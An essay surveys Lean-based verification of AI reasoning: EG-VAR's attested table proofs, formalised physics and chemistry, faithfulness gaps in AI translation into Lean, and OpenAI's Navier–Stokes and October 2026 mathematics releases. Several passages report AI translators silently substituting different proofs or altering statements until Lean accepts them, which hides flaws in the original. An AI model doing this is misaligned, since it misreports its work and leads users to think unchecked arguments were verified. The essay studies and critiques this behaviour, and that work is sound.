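A system can at least guard against invented numbers by requiring every figure in a proof to come from a recorded query to a data source. EG-VAR, the system described in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), does this for questions about tables and marks an answer as verified only if it comes with a Lean proof.

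### How EG-VAR works

The system has four layers:

1. Tools look up cells in a table and compute sums, averages and maxima. They are ordinary Python code, and they record each query with its result. Ren calls such a result "attested", and a proof may use it as evidence.
2. A list of rules for each table turns facts about its cells into statements about the world. Ren calls these rules "lifts".
3. Lean's kernel checks the proof.
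4. A language model chooses the queries, proposes an answer and writes the proof.

Users have to trust every layer except the language model. The model can write any proof, but it cannot add an attested result, because only the program can insert one, after running a query. A statement cannot count as verified without an attested result. Ren also defines three weaker grades: supported, plausible and speculative. A proof can lower a statement's grade but never raise it, so a conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise.

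One of Ren's examples is the question of which state has the highest HIV incidence rate. The system answers it as follows:

1. The model asks for the row with the largest value in the "incidence rate" column.
2. The tool finds the row and records its value, along with the entry "alabama" in its "state" column.
3. The program adds two facts about the table to the proof file: this row has the highest rate, and its state is "alabama".
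4. A lift combines them into the statement that Alabama has the highest rate.
5. The model gives "alabama" as the answer and writes a proof that uses the lift. The kernel accepts it, and the system publishes the answer with the proof.

In simplified notation, the lift looks like this:

```
axiom state_column_names_the_row (column name : String) (r : Row) (v : Value) :
    Verified (LargestIn column r v) →
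    Verified (Entry r "state" name) →
    Verified (HighestState column name v)
```

If the model had proposed "texas", the kernel would have rejected the proof, because no attested fact puts Texas in that row. The system abstains if the model runs out of attempts or the table has no lift for the kind of statement the question requires.

Lean accepts the lift without proof because it is declared as an `axiom`. The lift assumes that each row stands for one state. If the table had separate rows for men and women, the largest value might belong to the men of one state while another state had the higher overall rate. The lift would then be wrong, but Lean would still accept the proof.

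### What the theorems guarantee

Ren proves two theorems about verified answers. The first is that every observation in the proof comes from a recorded tool call, and every other assumption belongs to EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's three standard axioms or the table's lifts. The second is that every step of the proof follows Lean's rules. The second is true of any Lean proof, so EG-VAR adds the guarantee about observations.

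Both theorems assume that the kernel, the library and the Python program work correctly. They do not cover errors from a misread question, a wrong lift or false data in the table, and Ren acknowledges these limits.

Ren describes the lifts as "audited", but AI models did most of the auditing. One model drafted the lifts, another reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring problems across whole batches and did not edit individual lifts. One table of country populations needed 63 lifts.

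Anyone can recheck a published proof in Lean without running the language model again. But the proof file contains the tool results as axioms, so an auditor who doesn't trust the publisher also needs the original table and the log of queries.

### The tests

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a collection of questions about tables. In two further sets of 20 questions, Ren altered one or two cells so that the table contradicted what a model would have learned in training. The large changes included cutting Egypt's population to 12. The small ones included lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, which put it below Monte Rosa. These are the numbers of correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, counting agreement with the altered table as correct:

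| Setup | Original tables (120) | Large changes (20) | Small changes (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table alone | 107 | 16 | 10 |
| All tools | 113 | 16 | 18 |
| Tools selected for each table | 114 | 16 | 18 |
| EG-VAR | 120 | 20 | 20 |

EG-VAR's perfect score on the original tables overstates its advantage, because it received each question already translated into a correct formal goal, while the other setups received only the English. One question asked "which time" had the lowest local magnitude. The expected answer was a date in 1954, which the formal goal specified, but the model with tools gave a time of day. Other differences were real mistakes, as when the model counted 40 people although only 14 met the condition. A fairer comparison would have given the formal goals to every setup.

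When Sonnet wrote the formal goals itself, the system gave 101 correct answers, compared with 114 when the same model used tools but no proofs. In four cases (3.3%), it proved an answer to a wrongly formalised question. One of these questions was how many hurricanes occurred in September. The table had entries such as "September 1979", but the formal goal required an exact match with "September", so the system certified 9 instead of 19. In five cases, the system had recorded that the question was ambiguous and chosen a reading other than the expected one. Ren attributes two further disagreements to errors in the benchmark. The system certified no answer to the remaining eight questions.

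Ren reports a lower rate of wrong formalisations, 1.7%, for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. But Ren seems to have run Opus only on nine questions that Sonnet had failed, so this figure depends on the assumption that Opus would have done as well as Sonnet on the other 111.

The altered tables show that a model with ordinary tools can look up figures and still give an answer that contradicts them. When asked whether Egypt or Yemen has the larger population, Sonnet looked up both figures, 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and answered "Egypt". It did so in all three attempts, even when the question began with "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered "Yemen". With tools but no proof checking, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the altered tables in all 40 cases, so EG-VAR's advantage over ordinary tool use may depend on the model.

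EG-VAR can certify a falsehood that is already in the data. Its answer about Yemen matches the table but is false. Egypt had about 85 million people, and anyone would suspect a typing error if a country's population were listed as 12. Sonnet's answer was true, although it contradicted the table.

Ren's single-author workshop paper, which tests one company's models on small tables, supports the modest claim that a program can tie the figures in an answer to recorded queries and that a proof assistant can enforce the tie. It does not give a reliable error rate. Even if each set of 20 altered questions were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Most of the original questions needed only one piece of evidence. Ren argues that lifts are worth writing because many questions can reuse them, but the main test asked only one question per table.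 The tests also did not include conflicting sources or data that change over time.

### Chemistry and physics in Lean

Other researchers start from a scientific theory instead of a table and prove what follows from it. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) does this for Boyle's law, the equations of motion under constant acceleration, and two theories of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. While the researchers were preparing the paper, a wrong symbol got into one equation in the text. Lean would have rejected the equation at once, but the researchers and peer reviewers missed the error, and a reader of the preprint found it.

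Formalisation also makes scientists write down conditions that a derivation on paper can leave out. The Brunauer–Emmett–Teller (BET) theory of 1938 describes gas that settles on a surface in layers, and its derivation sums over infinitely many layers. The sums are finite only if the gas pressure, as a fraction of the pressure at which the gas condenses, lies strictly between 0 and 1. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original derivation did not state this condition.

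Chemists use the BET theory to measure the surface area of porous materials. They record how much gas a sample takes up at different pressures and fit a straight line:

```
p / (n(1 − p)) = ((C − 1) / (n_m C)) · p + 1 / (n_m C)
```

Here `p` is the relative pressure, `n` is the amount of gas taken up, and `C` reflects how strongly the first layer binds. The slope and intercept sum to `1/n_m`, where `n_m` is the amount of gas that would cover the surface in a single layer, so the line gives the surface area. But real data follow a straight line over only part of the pressure range, and the chemist must choose which points to fit. Ugwuanyi and colleagues cite a study in which 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements. For some materials, the largest reported area was more than five times the smallest.

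LeanBET makes this choice by fixed rules taken from an existing program, BETSI. It fits a line to every run of consecutive points, discards the fits that break certain physical criteria and selects one of the rest. The researchers proved that LeanBET tries every run, that each line minimises the squared error, and that the selected fit meets the criteria. LeanBET's results matched BETSI's to machine precision for 18 of 19 materials and differed by 0.03% for the other.

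The proofs are about exact real numbers, but the program calculates with rounded ones, so the proofs do not cover rounding errors. They also do not show that the rules pick the physically right range. Laboratories that adopt LeanBET should get the same area from the same measurements. This removes one source of disagreement, but the area could still be wrong.

Physlib, the largest Lean library for physics, covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, explain that its contributors choose a starting point, such as the equations of a particular model, and prove what follows, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. They write physical assumptions as premises of each theorem, because adding them to Lean as axioms could introduce a contradiction.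 EG-VAR, by contrast, adds its lifts as axioms. Ren separates statements about the world from ordinary mathematical ones to contain any contradiction, but does not prove that the separation contains it.

### An error in a published theorem

In Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith describes finding that the main stability theorem of a widely cited 2006 paper was false. The paper concerns a model of particle physics with two Higgs fields instead of one. The model's potential energy must have a lower limit, because otherwise the fields could lose energy without end. The energy has this form:

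```
V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)
```

`K` is the overall strength of the fields, and `k` is a vector that describes how they combine. The 2006 paper's condition amounts to requiring that `J₄` is never negative and that `J₂` is nonnegative wherever `J₄` is zero. This gives the energy a lower limit for each fixed `k`. Tooby-Smith's counterexample, a potential with `J₂ = k₂` and `J₄ = (1 − k₁)²`, meets the condition.

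The problem appears when `k₁ = cos t` and `k₂ = −sin t` for a small angle `t`. The lowest energy at that angle is `−¼ cot²(t/2)`, which is about −25 when `t` is 0.2 and about −2,500 when `t` is 0.02. It falls without limit as `t` approaches zero, so the potential has no lower bound even though each angle has a minimum. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the potential is unstable although it meets the condition.

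The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith expects it to have little effect on later work. To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, it is the first non-trivial error that formalisation has uncovered in a physics paper. The paper was among the first research papers in physics that anyone tried to formalise, and Tooby-Smith picked it because it seemed easy to formalise and likely to be right. Finding an error in such a paper is a reason to expect more in others, but a single case cannot show how common they are.

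### How much remains

Krippendorf and colleagues do not estimate how much of physics is left to formalise, and any estimate would be hard to make. Physics papers mix definitions, approximations and interpretation, so the hardest part is often deciding exactly what to prove. Some existing work is at college level, such as *Lean4Physics* (2025), which builds a system of physical units in Lean and uses it to test language models on physics problems. At research level, Douglas and colleagues formalised the construction of a quantum field whose particles have mass but do not interact, and proved that it satisfies a standard set of axioms.

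AI has made the proofs much easier to produce, but Krippendorf and colleagues find it weaker at choosing definitions and organising a library. Physlib therefore has a separate section with lighter review. Unlike Mathlib, it has no paid reviewers. Krippendorf and colleagues expect theoretical subjects with long derivations to benefit first, and think models fitted to data are less suitable. Two of them have a stake in the field, since Tooby-Smith started Physlib and Leopoldo Sarra works for a company that develops AI tools for formalisation.

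### What deduction cannot supply

When a chemist in Bobbin's team described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". The theory assumes, among other things, that all sites on the surface are alike, which is only roughly true of many materials. Bobbin and colleagues accept this and claim only to have checked the mathematics. Choosing a model that fits the material is a separate task that requires experiments.

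The proof also assumes that the data are accurate. If one state tests far more people for HIV than its neighbours, it will find more infections, so a table of diagnoses might rank it first even if the true rate is higher elsewhere. Attestation would not catch this, because it records only where a number was stored and which query returned it. Researchers could start further back, by recording the laboratory's readings and proving each step of the later analysis. This would leave fewer places for errors to enter, but the proof would still rely on the readings being accurate.

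Even perfect data do not entail a general law. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of past observations logically guarantees what the next one will show. Suppose inspectors test 300 doses from a large batch of vaccine and find no contamination. If at least 1% of the batch were contaminated and the inspectors had picked the doses at random, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Lean can check this calculation, but it can't check whether the inspectors picked the doses at random.

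The calculation also covers only one batch. To conclude anything about next year's vaccine, the manufacturer must also assume that the process will stay the same. The evidence for that premise is that similar processes have stayed the same before, so it relies on another inference from past to future. Adding the premise makes the argument valid, but Hume's problem then applies to the premise. The conclusion can still be reasonable, but its support comes in degrees.

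### Probability in place of proof

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that works with such degrees of support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2025) describes its two parts. One generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The main aim is safety, since a system that only makes predictions would have no goals of its own to pursue.

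The proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) matters for hallucination because the system would record most text as claims that somebody made. It would reserve the form of a plain factual statement for direct measurements, completed computations, proved results and hypotheses whose probability it has to estimate. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The system would treat this as evidence that the company made the statement, and would separately estimate the probability that the product is safe.

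The altered population table shows the difference from EG-VAR. Suppose the odds that Egypt has more people than Yemen are 9,999 to 1 before seeing the table, and that one table in 100 gets such a comparison wrong. By Bayes's rule, a table that puts Yemen ahead lowers the odds to 101 to 1, so Egypt is still about 99% likely to be larger. For two obscure countries with starting odds of 3 to 1, a table that contradicts those odds would lower the probability from 75% to about 3%. The table therefore has much more influence when little else is known than when it contradicts strong evidence.

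EG-VAR's grades cannot replace this calculation, because they do not reflect how doubts about separate premises add up. A conclusion that needs ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, would get the same grade as a single premise, although the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

A probability, however, is harder to audit than a proof. The result for Egypt depends on the starting odds and the assumed error rate, so a reader who disputes either will get a different answer. Bengio and colleagues call a prediction honest if it is calibrated and unaffected by the answer's possible consequences. They accept that an honest prediction can be wrong because the system has too little data or computing power, starts from a bad assumption, or considers no correct theory.

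Most of the relevant progress on Scientist AI in 2026 has been theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the system is unlikely to become dangerous through hidden goals. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. They also specify what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but do not provide a complete algorithm. That program would face much the same difficulty as the people or models who write EG-VAR's lifts, since both must decide what an entry in a source means as a statement about the world.

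Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation behind the project, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million to speed up the work, according to Fortin's *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu'à 300 M$ sur l'IA de Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The two approaches could work together, because Scientist AI would accept proved statements as facts. In the HIV example, a Lean proof could establish that Alabama has the highest figure in the table. Scientist AI could then estimate how likely the table is to reflect the true infection rate.

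## Does the checked formula say what the author meant?

A translation into Lean can easily change what a sentence means, as Mohammad and Sheikh show in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026). Their example is a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. They give three Lean versions. In simplified notation, with the premises before the sign ⊢ and the conclusion after it, these are:

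```
A.  K compact, K not empty, f continuous on K
    ⊢ ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

B.  K compact, f continuous on K
    ⊢ ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

C.  K compact, K not empty, f continuous on K
    ⊢ ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

Version A is faithful. It states that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every point of K.

Version B leaves out the condition that K is not empty. The empty set is compact but contains no points, so a function on it has no maximum. Version B is therefore false and has no proof.

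Version C puts "for every" before "there is", so it means that for each point y in K, there is a point x in K where f is at least as large as at y. This is always true, because x can be y itself. It holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Trying to prove them would reveal the error in version B but not the one in version C, which is much easier to prove than the real theorem.

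Version B also shows that a translator cannot go word by word. Like version B, the English sentence omits the condition that K is nonempty, because mathematicians take it for granted. Version B is the more literal translation, but the author meant version A.

### A wrong proof that comes out right

Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and the AI system has to find a proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. Success at this task does not show that the written proof is correct. The harder task is to translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and step keeps its meaning.

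They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a bad proof of it:

```
Written proof:   x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²
Correct factors: x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product in the written proof equals −1. The written proof is also wrong that neither factor of this product is negative, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The argument works with the correct factors, because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative in this range.

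Bastounis and colleagues gave the bad proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted. A user who looked only at Lean's result would conclude that the written proof was fine. In another test, the written proof was correct, but ChatGPT replaced it with a more direct one.

We should expect this from a loop in which a model revises its proof until Lean accepts it, because nothing in the loop compares the result with the written argument. If that argument is wrong, a faithful translation cannot pass, so the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. The new proof is useful to someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the argument in a student's homework or a colleague's manuscript is correct.

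### Four derivatives or five

The same thing happened in a major result. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents found it using a model that is not available to the public. The equations are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,    ∇·u = 0
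```

Here `u` is the fluid's velocity, `p` is its pressure and `f` is an external force. OpenAI proved that for a certain smooth force, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grows without bound in a finite time, although its total energy stays bounded. Mathematicians call this "blow-up". The company released a written proof and a Lean version.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the written and Lean versions and found that some intermediate results differ. One lemma concerns functions of two variables that are periodic in both. Given such a function F, the task is to find a function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. To limit the size of the derivatives of φ up to order m, the written lemma uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean version uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

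The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies and divide the size of each wave by a number that can be very small. Roughly speaking, this division uses up one of F's derivatives. In the written proof, the remaining terms shrink like 1/k³, where k is the frequency, which is just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/k⁴, so its lemma has to assume that F has one more derivative, which makes it weaker than the written one.

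The extra derivative does not weaken the final theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. The written argument for four derivatives takes only a few lines and looks correct. Lean did not check the bound in the paper, but the mismatch does not suggest a mistake.

In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the written proof and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the method. The written proof cites a known theorem that the Lean proof does not need. If the written proof had misapplied the theorem, Lean would not have detected the error.

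The formal theorem is proved, but the Lean proof does not verify the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written argument is correct. A correct formal proof is some evidence that the written one is correct, though far from a guarantee, so they go too far in saying that it gives no information about the written one. Suppose that of 100 written proofs, 50 are correct and 50 are wrong, and that 20 of the wrong ones are for false theorems. A Lean proof of the theorem rules out those 20, so the chance that the written proof is correct rises from 50% to 62.5%.

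Mathematicians have also been working through the written argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completes a two-part account meant to make OpenAI's proof readable, and claims no original contribution. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), also from Fudan University, builds a simpler proof on two of OpenAI's ideas. This work is better evidence for the main ideas of the written proof than the Lean files are. But people who rewrite a proof can repair a mistake without noticing it, so a rewrite does not certify every line of the original.

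### Harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that perfectly faithful translation is impossible in general. In their example, a textbook author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables. The author picks the polynomial numbered e and defines two numbers:

```
n_e = the least n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0
      has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k

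r_e = 1 / (n_e + 1)
```

The author then remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. This is basic algebra, but it makes sense only if n_e exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, n_e does not exist, because the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n.

Lean can hide this problem. Its library function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n_e the value 0 and r_e the value 1, and Lean accepts the proof about a number that the author failed to define.

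A perfect translator would have to recognise every such case. The proof that no program can do this has three main steps:

1. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general way to tell whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, showed that polynomials can imitate computer programs. For any program, some polynomial equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Nine unknowns are enough.
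2. For that polynomial, n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No program can decide this in every case, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. Such a device could test the inputs one by one and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if there is none, the search never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works either.

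They get even harder problems, with no upper limit on difficulty, by making the definition of n_e more complicated. On this basis, they state that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, though they later restrict the claim to problems at a finite level of a certain hierarchy of difficulty.

The theorem applies to a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to. People can also still check a particular translation. One line of algebra settles the case of x₁ + x₂ − n, and the researchers compared parts of OpenAI's proof with its Lean version themselves. Textbook authors normally define a number only when they can show that it exists.

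It is also debatable whether the example is about translation. The author's sentence is clear, but we don't know whether the number exists. A translator could write "there is a least n with this property, and the equation holds for it" without knowing either. This formula would express the author's claim even if the claim were false, though proving it would be hard. Bastounis and colleagues reach their conclusion because they count a claim as translatable only if the number exists. Their warning about default values still matters in practice, because ordinary Lean definitions contain many of them.

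### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

A formula can match the official statement of a problem without settling the question that specialists care about most. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The official statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows several kinds of answer. OpenAI proved one of them, option C, which is a blow-up with an external force.

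Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists are more interested in the equations without the force `f`. They want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the prize problem is settled but the most important one is not.

According to Howlett, three mathematicians posted a proof on 18 September that OpenAI's method cannot work for the version without a force. If the force is removed, the blow-up disappears. The proof leaves open whether a fluid without a force can blow up, since a different method might work. But specialists now have to consider that blow-up may require a force, a possibility few had taken seriously.

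Diego Córdoba defends the version with a force, pointing out that every known fluid is under some external force, such as gravity. However, the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in nature. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, describes the AI model as having exploited a loophole. This is a little misleading because, as Howlett also notes, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the approach of using a specially built force, so people had chosen to work on this version before the model did.

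Comparing the Lean statement with the prize statement would reveal no mismatch here, because the prize statement also allows the force. Only someone who knows why the problem matters can judge whether the prize statement is the right specification.

### How often translations change the meaning

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems go wrong when translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as correct if Lean found it well formed and two language models each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. With an agent based on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, Lean accepted translations of 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also received the required scores from both models.

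Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that had passed Lean but not the judges. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. So at least 54 of the 198 translations that Lean accepted (27%) did not state what the textbook stated.

Some errors are very hard to see. One textbook statement was that any non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. One of the language-model judges and one of the human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

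Lean's error messages help models to write well-formed statements, but not always faithful ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to those messages and no other tools, the results changed as follows:

| | Without Lean's messages | With Lean's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Lean | 54 | 203 |
| Also accepted by the judges | 45 | 127 |
| Accepted by Lean only | 9 | 76 |

The messages nearly tripled the number of translations that satisfied the judges. But they also multiplied the number of well-formed translations that did not satisfy them, presumably because the model kept changing the formula until Lean accepted it.

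Newer models do much better. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that Lean accepted for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. It rejected 54 translations that Lean had accepted, but two newer AI models reviewed those and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both.

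Most of a judge's rejections can be wrong when the judge is less reliable than the system it is judging. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, about 79% of its rejections will be correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, about 8% of its rejections will be correct.

The count of four errors is incomplete. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and in an earlier test the review missed about one error in six. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Research papers may be harder to translate because they introduce new definitions.

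Nearly all of these textbook statements were true, but anyone who uses Lean to check a written proof also needs to know whether false statements stay false when translated. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model alter each one to make it false. If Lean can prove the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed its meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call "silent correction".

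In one case, a step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5 and gave the result 45, while an altered version of the step gave 51. A translation program called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but treated it as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered step's premise was impossible. Any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so Lean could prove the false step.

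All four programs trained specially to translate into Lean often made silent corrections, while general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made them much less often. The specialised program that was best at translating true steps was also the most likely to correct false ones. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training programs to produce correct Lean proofs.

The benchmark can prove that a translator is unfaithful, but a perfect score does not rule this out. A program would get one by translating every true step as "0 = 0" and every false step as "0 = 1".

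Large projects can go wrong in the same ways. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were in Lean. Jack McCarthy wrote on the Lean community's forum that he could not find one without a fatal error. The project had mostly used other AI systems to check that its translations were faithful.

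### Ways to check a translation

One way to check a formula is to have a model translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Mohammad and Sheikh compared this method with asking a language model to judge the formula directly, using a collection of correct and deliberately altered Lean statements. With both methods set to wrongly flag about 3% of the correct statements, translating back caught 58.9% of the altered ones and direct judging caught 63.3%.

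Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back may also be unfaithful. A model that recognises the theorem about maxima might describe version C as the familiar theorem, although the formula is different. Even a perfect translation would not expose the error about matrices. In both the formula and the textbook, the set is closed under products and inverses. The error comes from how Lean's library defines "inverse". To find it, someone has to read that definition or try a special case, such as the set that contains only the zero matrix.

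Mohammad and Sheikh propose comparing statements by what follows from them and what they follow from, and report that this catches 89.6% of the altered statements. But their definition of faithfulness counts any two theorems as equivalent. It requires only that each statement can be proved from Lean's library to imply the other, and once both have proofs, each trivially does. By this definition, the useless version C would be equivalent to version A. Their program limits each proof search to 30 seconds, which may prevent some of these trivial matches, but then the result depends on how good the search is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their equivalence test by requiring each proof to use the other statement.

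Other tools check meaning and proof separately. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, which looks for a Lean counterpart to each definition and theorem in a paper. A language model judges whether each counterpart matches the original. An ordinary program checks whether the Lean proof is complete, so the model cannot make an unfinished proof count as finished.

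In one project, LeanTrail found the same kind of mistake as in version C. A theorem about arithmetic progressions stated that a single constant works in every case, but the Lean version allowed a different constant for each case.

Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects. It put 91.8% of them in the right category with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. When Gemini labelled an item fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors, but it recognised only about half of the seven items that really were fully formalised. With so few of these items, the rates are very rough. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm every positive result.

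These tools compare statements, but checking a written proof also requires following its steps. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a proof into small steps. Checking every step in Lean would take too much computation, so a language model first looks for suspicious ones, and the system checks only the earliest of these and a few steps before it. It uses Lean's result for a step only if a language model has scored the translation as faithful. This could help with the bad proof about the cubic, because Lean would reject the wrong factorisation if the system selected that step.

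FaithSieve's task was to find the first error in a proof or recognise that there was none. It succeeded on 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style problems, compared with 72.3% for the same language model without Lean. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. This is a clear improvement, but FaithSieve still got roughly 16% to 19% of the proofs wrong.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, aim for Lean proofs that follow the original proofs sentence by sentence. They worked on 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Their rules require each Lean proof to cover every sentence, keep the steps in order, and use each earlier result that Euclid cites before the step that depends on it. Programs check some of these rules, and human experts check whether each step keeps its meaning. They found at least 52 gaps, including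 two wrong citations in the translated text.

Mao and colleagues argue that a Lean proof cannot be completely faithful to the original, because Lean requires steps that the original leaves out. Euclid's sixth proposition is that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that the sides AB and AC are unequal, then writes "Let AB be greater" and never discusses the case in which AC is greater. The Lean proof has to add an argument that the second case works like the first. The addition is harmless here because the triangle is symmetrical, but in another proof the missing case might be where the argument fails.

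## Is a checked proof enough for scientific knowledge?

A proof can be valid, and its formal statement can mean exactly what its author intended, even if nobody understands why the theorem is true. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long disagreed about what such a proof is worth. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. They also argued that formal proofs about computer programs could not earn the same confidence, because these proofs were so long and mechanical that nobody would read them.

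When formal proofs took years to write, few people had to decide whether a checked proof was enough for scientific knowledge. But on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics.

### The release of October 2026

The manuscripts came from an unreleased OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

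OpenAI's announcement mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gives no number. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, says OpenAI counted 300 main results formalized in Lean for 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a response to the release, gives OpenAI's figure as 162 papers. The two counts may use different units, since 162 would be 44% of the 372 problems. On either count, most of the manuscripts had no complete formal proof. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

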